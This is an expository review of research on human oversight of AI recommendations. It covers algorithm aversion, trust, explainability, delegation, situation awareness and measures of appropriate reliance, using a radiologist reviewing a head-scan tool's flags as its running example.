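# Algorithm aversion, trust, explainability and delegation in research on human oversight of AI recommendations

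## Overseeing an AI recommendation and the four research traditions

Human oversight of AI recommendations means that a person checks what an AI system proposes and steps in when the proposal looks wrong. AI systems now support or automate decisions in medicine, education, finance and law, and lawmakers count on this oversight as a safeguard in high-risk uses, as in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. How well the safeguard works depends on what the person does with the recommendation, which four groups of researchers have studied. Algorithm aversion researchers study people's reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, even when it is better than the human alternative. Trust researchers study an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Explainability researchers study explanations of why a system produced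 a given output. Delegation researchers study people who hand a decision to a system, usually before seeing its output.

### A flagged head scan

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital case that any of the four research traditions could have used as an example. An AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of acute haemorrhage (sudden bleeding). A radiologist reviews the tool's output, reads the images and makes a time-critical decision about treatment. A false alarm and a correct flag can look much the same on the screen. Accepting a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary intervention, while overriding a correct flag leaves a real bleed untreated.

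Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the people who do it, train them and give them a place in its structure, and a colleague who happens to glance at the screen does not count as one of them.

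In the hospital, several people share the work of oversight. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance after it goes into use. One person can hold more than one role. The radiologist who reads the scan with the tool's help, notices a false alarm, overrides it and reports the pattern is both a user and an overseer. Most experiments reproduce this double role by having one person respond to one recommendation. So an overseer is anyone who receives an AI system's recommendation and can accept, change or reject it, or who monitors the system and can intervene.

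Gaube and colleagues give three aims for the person overseeing an AI system, each more demanding than the last. The least demanding is handover, in which the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the CT tool cannot process a scan, the radiologist reads it unaided, which works only if he or she knows enough about the current situation to take over safely. Error detection is more demanding because the tool has given a wrong answer, which the radiologist has to notice and decide whether to override. Success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether this radiologist can detect it, and whether the available remedy works.

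The highest aim is synergy, where the human and AI together do better than either would alone. To reach it, the radiologist must reject enough of the wrong outputs while leaving enough of the right ones alone. A radiologist who overrode every flag would catch every false alarm but also discard every correct warning. Oversight at this level therefore has to reduce the risks from the human's own interventions as well as those from the AI.

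### Three ways to arrange the encounter

Experimenters bring the person and the recommendation together in three ways, and the choice affects what they find.

In a judge-advisor design, a person (the judge) gives an answer, sees advice from an AI (the advisor), and then gives a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows what the advice changed. If researchers had only a final answer that agreed with the AI, they couldn't tell whether the advice persuaded the person or the two would have agreed anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty used a sequential procedure, and four showed the advice alongside the case (some studies count in both categories). Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so the typical judge in this research is not a trained specialist such as a radiologist.

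The second arrangement shows the advice together with the case. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), which classified the forms of AI help in papers from four computing conferences, calls this "immediate assistance". *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls it the AI-first workflow and calls the judge-advisor order the human-first workflow. According to the summary in that paper, people who see the advice immediately feel more confident, decide faster and rate the AI as more practical, whereas people who must commit to a judgment before seeing it follow fewer erroneous recommendations.

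An experiment with professionals complicates the idea that it is safer for people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-ray images of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings each image showed. Eleven saw the AI's estimates along with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the estimates and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its estimates from the start marked that finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded a diagnosis first. The difference only just met the study's rather lenient threshold for statistical significance.

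The radiologists in the two-step group changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, about 5% of the cases in which their provisional diagnosis and the AI's flag disagreed. Whether that is good depends on who was right, so Fogliato and colleagues also looked at findings on which experts seldom disagree, where the correct answer is most certain. When the AI was correct, the radiologists who saw its output at once were right 96% of the time, and those in the two-step group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The differences are small and the groups very small, so the exact values are unreliable. But asking for a provisional diagnosis lowered agreement with the AI whether or not the AI was right, and there was no sign that it made the radiologists better at telling good advice from bad.

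In the third arrangement, the person hands the case to the AI without an output to inspect, and must rely on what they expect of the system and of the case. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) gave survey participants a scale with four levels of delegation: the person does the task alone, the person leads with AI help, the AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation when appropriate, or the task is fully automated. Under full automation, the AI decides and acts once it has the task and, in the survey's words, "you do nothing". For the head scan, this would be automated triage, in which the tool sorts patients by urgency and a radiologist has little involvement.

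Real work mixes these arrangements. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that people usually delegate in steps, assigning part of the work, inspecting the result and sometimes taking the work back, rather than making a single decision at the start or end of a task. On this view, somebody who delegates broadly but takes back control in time may oversee a system better than somebody who delegates little and inspects nothing. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, makes a related criticism. Participants usually decide one case at a time in separate trials, while people at work also train on the system, fit it into a workflow and gain experience through repeated use. All three arrangements therefore isolate a moment from a longer history, and an overseer's habits may come mostly from that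 history.

### Where the four traditions began

Research on algorithm aversion, which set out to prevent good advice from being wasted, grew out of a debate in clinical psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether clinicians or statistical formulas make better predictions about patients, and the debate over "clinical versus actuarial" judgement continued for decades. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* reproduces a 2017 definition by Prahl and Van Swol that traces people's discounting of automated advice back to that debate. For a long time, researchers focused on showing repeatedly that formulas did better. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a roadmap for forensic science, researchers began to ask why people resist algorithms as these became more prominent in the 1990s,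 because a superior algorithm achieves nothing if people will not use it.

Trust research began with machines and their operators. As engineers automated aircraft, nuclear plants and factories, the operator's job shifted from doing the task to supervising the equipment that did it, which engineers call supervisory control. The field's central text is John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper, which presented a model of trust in automation. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, note that Lee and See had in mind workplace systems such as autopilots and automated navigation, where misplaced trust can be costly or catastrophic. Lee and See worried that operators would rely on automation that did not deserve trust (misuse) or leave good automation switched off (disuse). Trust researchers therefore considered both errors from the start, while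 early work on algorithm aversion looked mainly at disuse.

Explainability research predates the current wave of AI. In the late 1970s and 1980s, programmers of expert systems, which reasoned with hand-written rules and often gave medical advice, added functions that explained a conclusion by showing the rules behind it. Deep neural networks do not contain such rules, and *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) says there is no prospect of getting an intelligible reasoning trace from a model that is not symbolic. The US defence research agency DARPA later funded a programme on explainable AI, which Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, credit with driving a surge of interest in the field. The concern was that nobody could check an opaque system, but people wanted to check it for different reasons. *Stakeholders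 in Explainable AI* distinguishes developers, who want to verify how the system works, from users, who want assurance that they can trust its outputs. An explanation that helps a developer may therefore be of little use to a radiologist who has only a minute to consider it.

Research on delegation has the most scattered origins of the four traditions. From the mid-1990s, as personal computers and the internet spread, developers built software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, for instance to manage tasks. At the 1997 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes held a panel on whether people should operate software directly or leave jobs to such agents. Researchers in information systems, the discipline that studies how organisations use computers, later studied the same choice for AI. The failure of concern in this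 tradition is a bad division of labour, in which people keep work that the system would do better or hand over work that it does worse.

### Who publishes where, and who reads whom

Research on algorithm aversion belongs mainly to psychology, forecasting and the study of judgement, although *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* covers 61 articles from 1950 to 2018 across disciplines. Explainability research belongs to computer science and is divided between machine learning and human-computer interaction. Research on delegation appears in information systems and human-computer interaction.

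Research on trust is the most scattered of the four traditions and also the best mapped. Benk and colleagues collected 1,156 empirical articles on trust in AI. Technology-focused fields such as computer science and robotics produced 57.8% of them, and the social sciences and psychology produced 17.8%. Human factors, which studies how people work with machines and is the field in which Lee and See published, contributed only 3%. Yet about a quarter of all the articles cite Lee and See, and most of the other highly influential works also come from human factors, so computer scientists now do much of the measuring with ideas from that field.

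Abdul and colleagues tried to find out, for explainability, whether the four traditions draw on one another. They mapped 289 core papers and the 12,412 papers that cite them, and found that work on explanation in AI and machine learning was "relatively isolated" from work on the same subject in human-computer interaction. The newer research on interpretable models had weak links even to the older research on explaining expert systems, and it drew little on cognitive psychology, which has long studied what makes an explanation useful to people. Much of this newer research tested methods on standard datasets rather than on users.

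The map by Benk and colleagues, which covers articles up to 2023, gives a somewhat more hopeful picture. One cluster of works that later papers often cite together contains a 2018 paper on algorithm aversion by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues and two landmarks of explainability: Tim Miller's 2019 review of how people explain things, and the 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's individual predictions. So people who study trust in AI do read about aversion and explanation, but a shared reference list is weak evidence of shared ideas. The LIME paper, which has "Why Should I Trust You?" in its title, is the most cited article in the collection, yet Benk and colleagues point out that it never defines trust. In its experiments, participants said whether they would trust a prediction or chose a classifier.

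Other papers borrow more heavily across the research traditions. Automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence, comes from research on machines, while algorithm aversion comes from research on judgement. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* treats them as opposite errors on a single scale, too much trust and too little. Raees and Papangelis likewise use both to account for people who follow wrong advice and people who reject right advice. Benk and colleagues bring delegation into the trust literature by defining reliance as what a person does after delegating a task to a system. Their example is a physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions. That physician has seen the predictions, but people who delegate in experiments usually have not, so "delegation" covers two different situations, and a result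 about one may not hold for the other.

Research on oversight now brings these strands together. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on both explainability and human factors, and adopts from earlier work four requirements for an effective overseer. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and mitigate a risk, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. The radiologist with the flagged scan can override the tool, and if they are also rested and conscientious, only the knowledge requirement remains in doubt. All four traditions bear on that requirement, and specifically on how an overseer knows when to rely on the system.

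## Situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection

An overseer needs some knowledge of an AI system that changes slowly, such as which kinds of case it handles badly, and some knowledge of what is happening now. Human factors researchers call the second kind situation awareness. Most of them start from the work of Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied fighter pilots, defined the term in 1988 and set out a full theory in 1995. By her definition, a person with situation awareness perceives the relevant elements of the surroundings (level 1), comprehends what they mean (level 2) and projects "their status in the near future" (level 3).

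### What the radiologist has to know

The radiologist with the flagged head scan has two things to be aware of, the patient and the tool.

In the patient's case, perception means noticing a bright patch on the scan and reading in the notes that the patient takes blood thinners. Comprehension means recognising the patch as fresh blood rather than a calcium deposit, which also looks bright on CT. Projection means expecting the bleed to grow over the next few hours, because the blood thinners slow clotting.

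When applied to the tool, perception means noticing which region it highlighted and what probability it gave. Comprehension means understanding why it flagged that region, perhaps because it reacts to any small bright patch. Projection means anticipating whether it will be right on the next scan, such as one of an older patient with many calcium deposits.

An overseer can understand a patient's case without understanding the tool. A radiologist who recognises calcium on a scan can reject the tool's flag for bleeding without knowing why the tool raised it, and may be just as surprised by the next false alarm. A colleague who knows that the tool confuses calcium with blood will question a flag even before interpreting the scan. Knowledge of the tool matters more as AI systems become better than their overseers at the task, because overseers can then no longer check an answer by redoing the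 work.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on military teams, treats awareness of an AI system as a separate subject. This awareness covers the system's status, its current and expected performance, and the information it has to work with. The committee says people also need to be aware of themselves. For example, a radiologist at the end of a night shift should know that tiredness makes a missed bleed more likely, and perhaps pass the scan to someone else.

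In her 1995 theory, Endsley defines situation awareness as a state of knowledge and calls the process of reaching it situation assessment. A radiologist does situation assessment when examining images, opening the patient's notes or asking a colleague. Two radiologists can reach the same knowledge in different ways, and a careful search can still lead to a wrong belief.

The decision comes after situation awareness and can go wrong even when that awareness is good. One radiologist may know that a flag is false but lack the authority to override it, while another may know almost nothing about the situation and choose correctly by luck. Situation awareness also differs from a mental model, which is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works in general. A mental model helps the person interpret the current situation but doesn't include information about it.

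### Measuring what a person knows

Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher halts a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, blanks the screen and asks about the situation. The researcher then scores each answer against the simulator's record of the true state.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) used the method with 24 US Army aviators, who handled four cockpit-like tasks on a computer while automation did some of the work. To test perception, the researchers asked, for example, for the current setting of the warning lights. To test comprehension, they asked which tasks the automation had run during the previous round, and to test projection, how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate their workload.

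Halting the simulation interrupts the task under study, and the questions can teach participants what to watch for next time. Participants also answer from memory, so the researcher cannot tell something they noticed and forgot from something they never saw. A less obvious weakness is that someone has to decide beforehand what participants ought to know, and that choice strongly affects what their answers show. For example, a pilot who correctly answers the question about the workload prompt has anticipated the experiment's timetable, which is different from anticipating the automation's next action.

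The main alternative is self-rating. R. M. Taylor built the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) from features of awareness that aviators themselves picked out, and participants fill it in after the task. The usual score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply),

where demand is how much attention the situation required and supply is how much the person had to give. SART needs no simulator and interrupts nothing. But people cannot report what they failed to notice, so a radiologist who missed a warning may feel fully informed. The formula also mixes in workload. Someone who found the task demanding gets a lower score, even if they knew exactly what was going on.

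Vogl and colleagues used both SAGAT and SART with the same aviators, and the two methods gave different results. Across four versions of the automation, average comprehension on the SAGAT questions ranged from 0.57 to 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-rated understanding stayed between 4.22 and 4.46 on a seven-point scale, and none of the SART ratings differed significantly. With a sample of 24, the study could have missed a small difference in the ratings. Still, the aviators' comprehension varied a good deal and they did not seem to notice, so asking overseers whether they are following the system is probably a poor way to measure their understanding.

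### Out of the loop

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person who only supervises a process tends to lose this knowledge. She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at both jobs. Studies of vigilance had found that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use, and because an operator who has not been controlling the process has no up-to-date picture of it and may not have time to build one in an emergency.

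Bainbridge also identified a problem that overseers of AI now face. If a computer makes decisions faster than the operator can and uses more information, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

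Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a simulated car-navigation task and an expert system that offered five levels of automation: participants decided alone, the system gave advice, it acted once the participant agreed, it acted unless the participant objected, or it decided everything. The system then failed, and participants had to continue without it. Those who had used full automation had lower situation awareness and were slower to decide just after the failure. Intermediate levels did less harm. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, since people do less with the information when they receive a finished decision than when they have to make one.

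Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) report in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that an intermediate degree of automation improved perception but not comprehension. Endsley (1996) wrote that full automation lowered comprehension but left perception intact. In both accounts, comprehension was harder to preserve than perception, so keeping the data on the overseer's screen may not be enough to ensure that they understand the situation.

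Later experiments mostly show a trade-off. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and worsens recovery when the automation fails. This makes it hard to decide how much to automate, because the gains appear every day but the losses appear only when something fails. AI systems that carry out many steps on their own are even harder to supervise because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the supervisor needs a mental model of a large and varied stream of information.

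### Displays built on the three levels

If people stop working out for themselves what a system is doing, its designer can try to show them on the screen. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model for this purpose. An agent here is a system, such as a robot vehicle or a route planner, that observes its surroundings and adjusts its actions to reach a goal.

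Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe the model's three levels. Level 1 of the display gives the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 gives its reasoning for choosing one decision over another, including the constraints it faced. Level 3 gives the expected future state and the uncertainty about it. For the head-scan tool, these could be the flag, the image features behind the flag, and the likely consequences of treating or waiting. The model is a checklist of information to display, and experiments are needed to test whether displaying it makes the person looking at it aware of the situation.

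Boyce and colleagues showed 45 students a simulated robot vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. The first group of 15 saw only the vehicle's current state, as four coloured icons for resources such as battery and communications. The second group also saw zones on the map that would help or hinder the vehicle, such as an area at risk of enemy shelling. The third group saw all of this, plus the resources the vehicle was expected to have left at the end of its route and how certain the information about the zones was. Each participant answered eight questions 18 times.

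When asked why the vehicle's resources had fallen, the first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. This gap is weak evidence that displaying reasoning helps, because the first group's display did not contain the answer. Boyce and colleagues left the question out of their comparison of all three groups. On the four questions they kept, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined test found some difference among the groups, but no single question showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

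The second and third groups did not differ significantly either, so the forecast brought no measurable gain. But the questions were badly suited to detecting one, because nearly all of them were about the present or the past, such as which resource had last fallen, and a forecast helps most with questions about the future.

Wright and colleagues measured both how people used an agent's advice and what they knew. In their first experiment, 60 participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while an agent called RoboLeader proposed route changes. It made 18 proposals over three missions, and six were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the proposals, a second group also saw the reason for each one, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it. Questions testing awareness arrived during the missions as messages from a commander, so the simulation did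 not have to stop.

| Average per participant | Proposal only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Perception score | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Comprehension score | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Projection score | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |

Participants who saw the reason accepted about two thirds fewer wrong proposals, but adding the age of the information undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail created ambiguity, which encouraged people to go along with the agent. The awareness scores do not follow this pattern. Comprehension did not differ significantly between the groups, and the third group had the highest perception and projection scores but accepted more than twice as many wrong proposals as the second group.

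One explanation is that the questions all tested awareness of the task. The perception questions were about people and objects in the simulated city, the comprehension questions about the participant's reasons for choosing a route, and the projection questions about the convoy's future. None directly tested whether participants understood RoboLeader, so the reason may have improved their awareness of the agent without affecting the scores.

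The second experiment gave participants information about the proposed route as well as their current one. Access to the agent's reasons then had little effect on how often they accepted wrong proposals. Perhaps people need reasons less when they can check a proposal on the map, although Wright and colleagues found that results in this experiment depended more on individual differences.

### The Army aviators and the opaque display

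In their summary, Vogl and colleagues report that opaque displays produced higher comprehension and projection than transparent ones, which runs against the case for transparency. They advise the Army to make opaque displays the default. The sample was small, but all 24 participants were qualified aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, making them far more relevant than a group of students.

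Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, an extra panel showed the current estimate of the aviator's workload and the thresholds at which the automation would take over a task or give it back. In the other two, called opaque sessions, the aviator saw only the switches that showed which tasks were automated. Sessions also varied in whether handoffs were voluntary, meaning the automation suggested a change and the aviator decided, or forced, meaning the change happened without the aviator's decision. The SAGAT results, again from 0 to 1, were as follows.

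| Display and handoff | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Transparent, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The claim about comprehension holds, mostly because of the forced handoffs. The claim about projection is the reverse of what was found. Projection averaged 0.63 with the transparent display and 0.29 with the opaque one across the two kinds of handoff, the largest effect of transparency on any SAGAT score.

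The mistake probably comes from the way Vogl and colleagues combined the awareness measures into one score that best separated the two displays. Opaque sessions scored higher, and the researchers interpreted this as better comprehension and projection. But projection has a negative weight, so poorer projection raises the score. In their conclusion, they instead credit transparency with "supporting projection".

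Their other reason for preferring opaque displays is that transparent ones raised workload, but the figures for this are also doubtful. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed between the displays. Of the separate workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the monitoring of warning lights showed a significant effect of transparency, and according to the results table, the aviators did better on both with the transparent display. The advice to default to opaque displays therefore has much weaker support than the summary suggests.

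The evidence for a difference between voluntary and forced handoffs is stronger. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when the aviators controlled the change and 0.64 when they did not, which fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that active involvement preserves understanding. Some of the gap may simply reflect memory, though, since an aviator who has flipped a switch will find it easier to say which tasks were automated.

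The table also shows that a good score at one level does not guarantee a good score at another. The transparent display with forced handoffs produced the lowest comprehension and the highest projection of the four conditions. This does not refute the cumulative model described by Wright and colleagues, in which nobody can project without first perceiving, because the comprehension question was about what the automation had done and the projection question was about an upcoming timed prompt.

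Evidence from elsewhere is limited but tends to favour transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for controlled experiments in safety-critical work and found 17. A later dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, tested transparency in collision avoidance by autonomous ships and found effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on mental workload. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* calls the experimental evidence "promising but incomplete" because transparency tends to improve awareness and help people use automation more accurately, but some designs increase mental workload or help with only some tasks.

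### Is the concept circular?

Some critics think that situation awareness explains nothing. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that the reasoning can be circular, as when an investigator says that a pilot erred because he lost situation awareness and then cites the error as evidence of the loss. In 2004 the accident researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel broadened the criticism, calling situation awareness a folk model, a familiar label that takes the place of an explanation. They argued that such labels do not break a failure down into measurable parts and that no observation could prove them wrong.

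Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued in 2008 that situation awareness is distinct from performance. Researchers can measure it by comparing what a person believes about the situation with its actual state, without looking at how well the person performs. Awareness and performance can also move in opposite directions, as when automation improves routine results while the operator understands less.

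The reply works for experiments that use SAGAT or a similar method. It is much weaker for accident reports, where the reasoning often remains circular because nobody questioned the pilot during the flight. Parasuraman and his co-authors could also point to a large body of data. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count means little without the number of studies in which it did not, and Endsley was assessing her own concept.

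In the RoboLeader experiment, acceptance of wrong proposals fell by two thirds while measured comprehension hardly changed. This supports the reply, because it shows that the two are separate measurements, but it also gives little reason to expect an awareness score to predict whether an overseer will reject bad advice.

### Whose awareness?

Neville Stanton, a British ergonomist, and his colleagues raised a different objection in 2006. They argued that situation awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, and that researchers who look for it in one person's head will miss most of it. They call this distributed situation awareness. In the hospital, the radiologist knows the patient's history, the clinical safety officer knows that false alarms have risen this month, and the tool's log contains the probability for every scan. No one person has all this information or needs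 it. On this view, the right information must reach the right place at the right time, so researchers should trace how it moves.

Endsley has responded that equipment holds information but is not aware of anything, and that her theory already covers teams. The National Academies committee uses her definition of team awareness, which is the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. A team can therefore have a piece of information and still fail if the person who needs it does not know it. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) nonetheless applies the three levels to AI systems, including how far ahead a system anticipates.

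Researchers may never agree on where awareness resides, but Stanton's approach draws attention to failures that a test of one overseer would miss. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time is unlikely to notice a slow rise in false alarms. If the safety officer notices the rise but has no routine way to warn the radiologists, each of them could pass a SAGAT test on the current case and still trust the tool too much.

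## Reliance and appropriate reliance: definitions and measures

Researchers use "reliance" to mean acting on a system's recommendation. A radiologist who trusts the head-scan tool too much does no harm until they act on one of its wrong answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that reliance is a behaviour, which an observer can see, whereas trust is an attitude. A bank customer may distrust an adviser and still decide that taking the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

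Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, case by case, and acting accordingly. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the ideal as following the AI if and only if it is correct, but add that people often cannot do this. An overseer has to decide whether to follow a recommendation before the correct answer is available.

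Part of the ideal is also impossible for anyone to achieve. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person could learn, from random errors, which do not. A radiologist can learn to doubt the head-scan tool on scans with calcium deposits. If the tool's errors were all random, the radiologist would do best to follow it every time, provided it was more accurate on average than they were, and otherwise to ignore it.

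### Measures of how much people rely

When the advice is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a bleed at 40%, the tool gives 80%, and the radiologist settles on 60%. The radiologist has moved 20 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in the appendix to their review, which would make it 2.)

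For yes/no decisions, the two common measures are:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions the person changed to match the AI's / decisions on which the person and the AI first disagreed

A high agreement fraction may mean only that the person would have given the same answers without the AI. The switch fraction avoids this problem because it counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. But none of the three formulas includes the correct answer, so someone who accepts every recommendation gets a perfect score of 1 on all of them.

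### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do take the correct answer into account. Both require a judge-advisor design, because they compare the person's first and final answers.

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched / all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

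relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their answer / all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect judgement would score 1 on each. Both exclude cases in which the person and the AI start with the same answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

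Suppose three reviewers judge the same 100 yes/no cases and give the same first answers. The reviewers and the AI are both right in 58 cases, only the reviewers are right in 12, only the AI is right in 22, and neither is right in 8. Each reviewer alone would therefore score 70%, and the AI alone 80%. All three reviewers keep their first answer when the AI agrees with it, so they differ only in how they handle the 34 cases where it disagrees.

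| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when only the AI was right (22 cases) | 11 | 20 | 18 |
| Switched when only the human was right (12 cases) | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 80% | 85% |

Final accuracy here is 58 + (22 × RAIR) + (12 × RSR).

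A switches after half of the good advice and half of the bad, which is no more selective than tossing a coin. A still scores five points higher than when working alone, because the AI is right more often than A when they disagree. B switches after 91% of the good advice and 83% of the bad, and scores 80%, the same as B would have scored by accepting every recommendation without reading the cases. C switches after 82% of the good advice and only 25% of the bad, and is the only one of the three who does better than the AI.

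The difference between those two percentages, which equals RAIR + RSR − 1, measures how well a reviewer tells good advice from bad. It is 0 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.57 for C. A reviewer who switched at random in a proportion p of the disagreements would score 70 + 10p percent on average, which is at most the AI's 80%. Random switching would give about 79% at B's rate and about 76% at C's, so judging particular cases added roughly one point to B's score and nearly nine to C's.

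Because of this, neither RAIR nor RSR means much without the other. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who received advice without explanations had an RSR of 0.72, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a good ability to recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was 0.30. They switched after 30% of the correct advice and 28% of the incorrect advice, so they barely distinguished between the two. They mostly kept their first answer, which produces a high RSR whatever the quality of the advice.

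An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. If an AI is usually right, people can raise the score simply by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. The paper warns against concluding that participants got better at telling good advice from bad, because the effect of explanations on how often they followed the AI did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice.

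RAIR and RSR also depend on the first answer being the person's own. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Partway through the project, the researchers noticed that repeated advice could influence the answers participants gave before they saw the next piece of advice. Someone who has learned to answer as the AI does will disagree with it less often, so the two measures will leave out many of the cases in which the AI had an effect. With three diseases to choose from, the participant and the AI can also give different wrong answers, such as cold and dengue when the patient has influenza, and neither formula covers this case.

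### One case under three definitions

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the research, which can lead to different judgments of the same decision. Suppose a radiologist mistakes a calcium deposit for blood, the tool makes the same mistake and flags a bleed, and the radiologist's final diagnosis is a bleed.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI tool independently reach the same wrong conclusion, and the radiologist keeps it after seeing the tool's advice. On the traditional view, this is over-reliance because the final decision matches wrong advice. On Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view, it is not a reliance outcome because the radiologist and the tool agreed from the start. Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced the dominance view in 2023 to study whether a technology's influence on its users does good or harm. On that view, the case is "detrimental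 reliance".

The traditional label seems unfair to the radiologist, who would have made the same mistake without the tool. But researchers who take the appropriateness view and discard every case of agreement will miss one kind of harm. The radiologist might have had doubts and looked again if the tool had not agreed. Detecting that harm would require a comparison group that reconsiders its first answers without advice.

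The choice of view changes the results considerably. The AI was wrong in 20 of the 100 cases above, and reviewer C's final answer was wrong in 11 of those 20. On the traditional view, C over-relied 55% of the time, although C had made the mistake before seeing the advice in 8 of the 11 cases. On the appropriateness view, C gave up a correct answer in 3 of the 12 cases where C was right at first and the AI was wrong, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance divides the same 3 cases by all 34 initial disagreements, which gives 9%. So a reader cannot compare over-reliance rates from two papers without checking what each one divides by.

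The dominance view's terms add to the confusion, because switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance" under that view but as appropriate reliance under the traditional view.

### What the 22 experiments found

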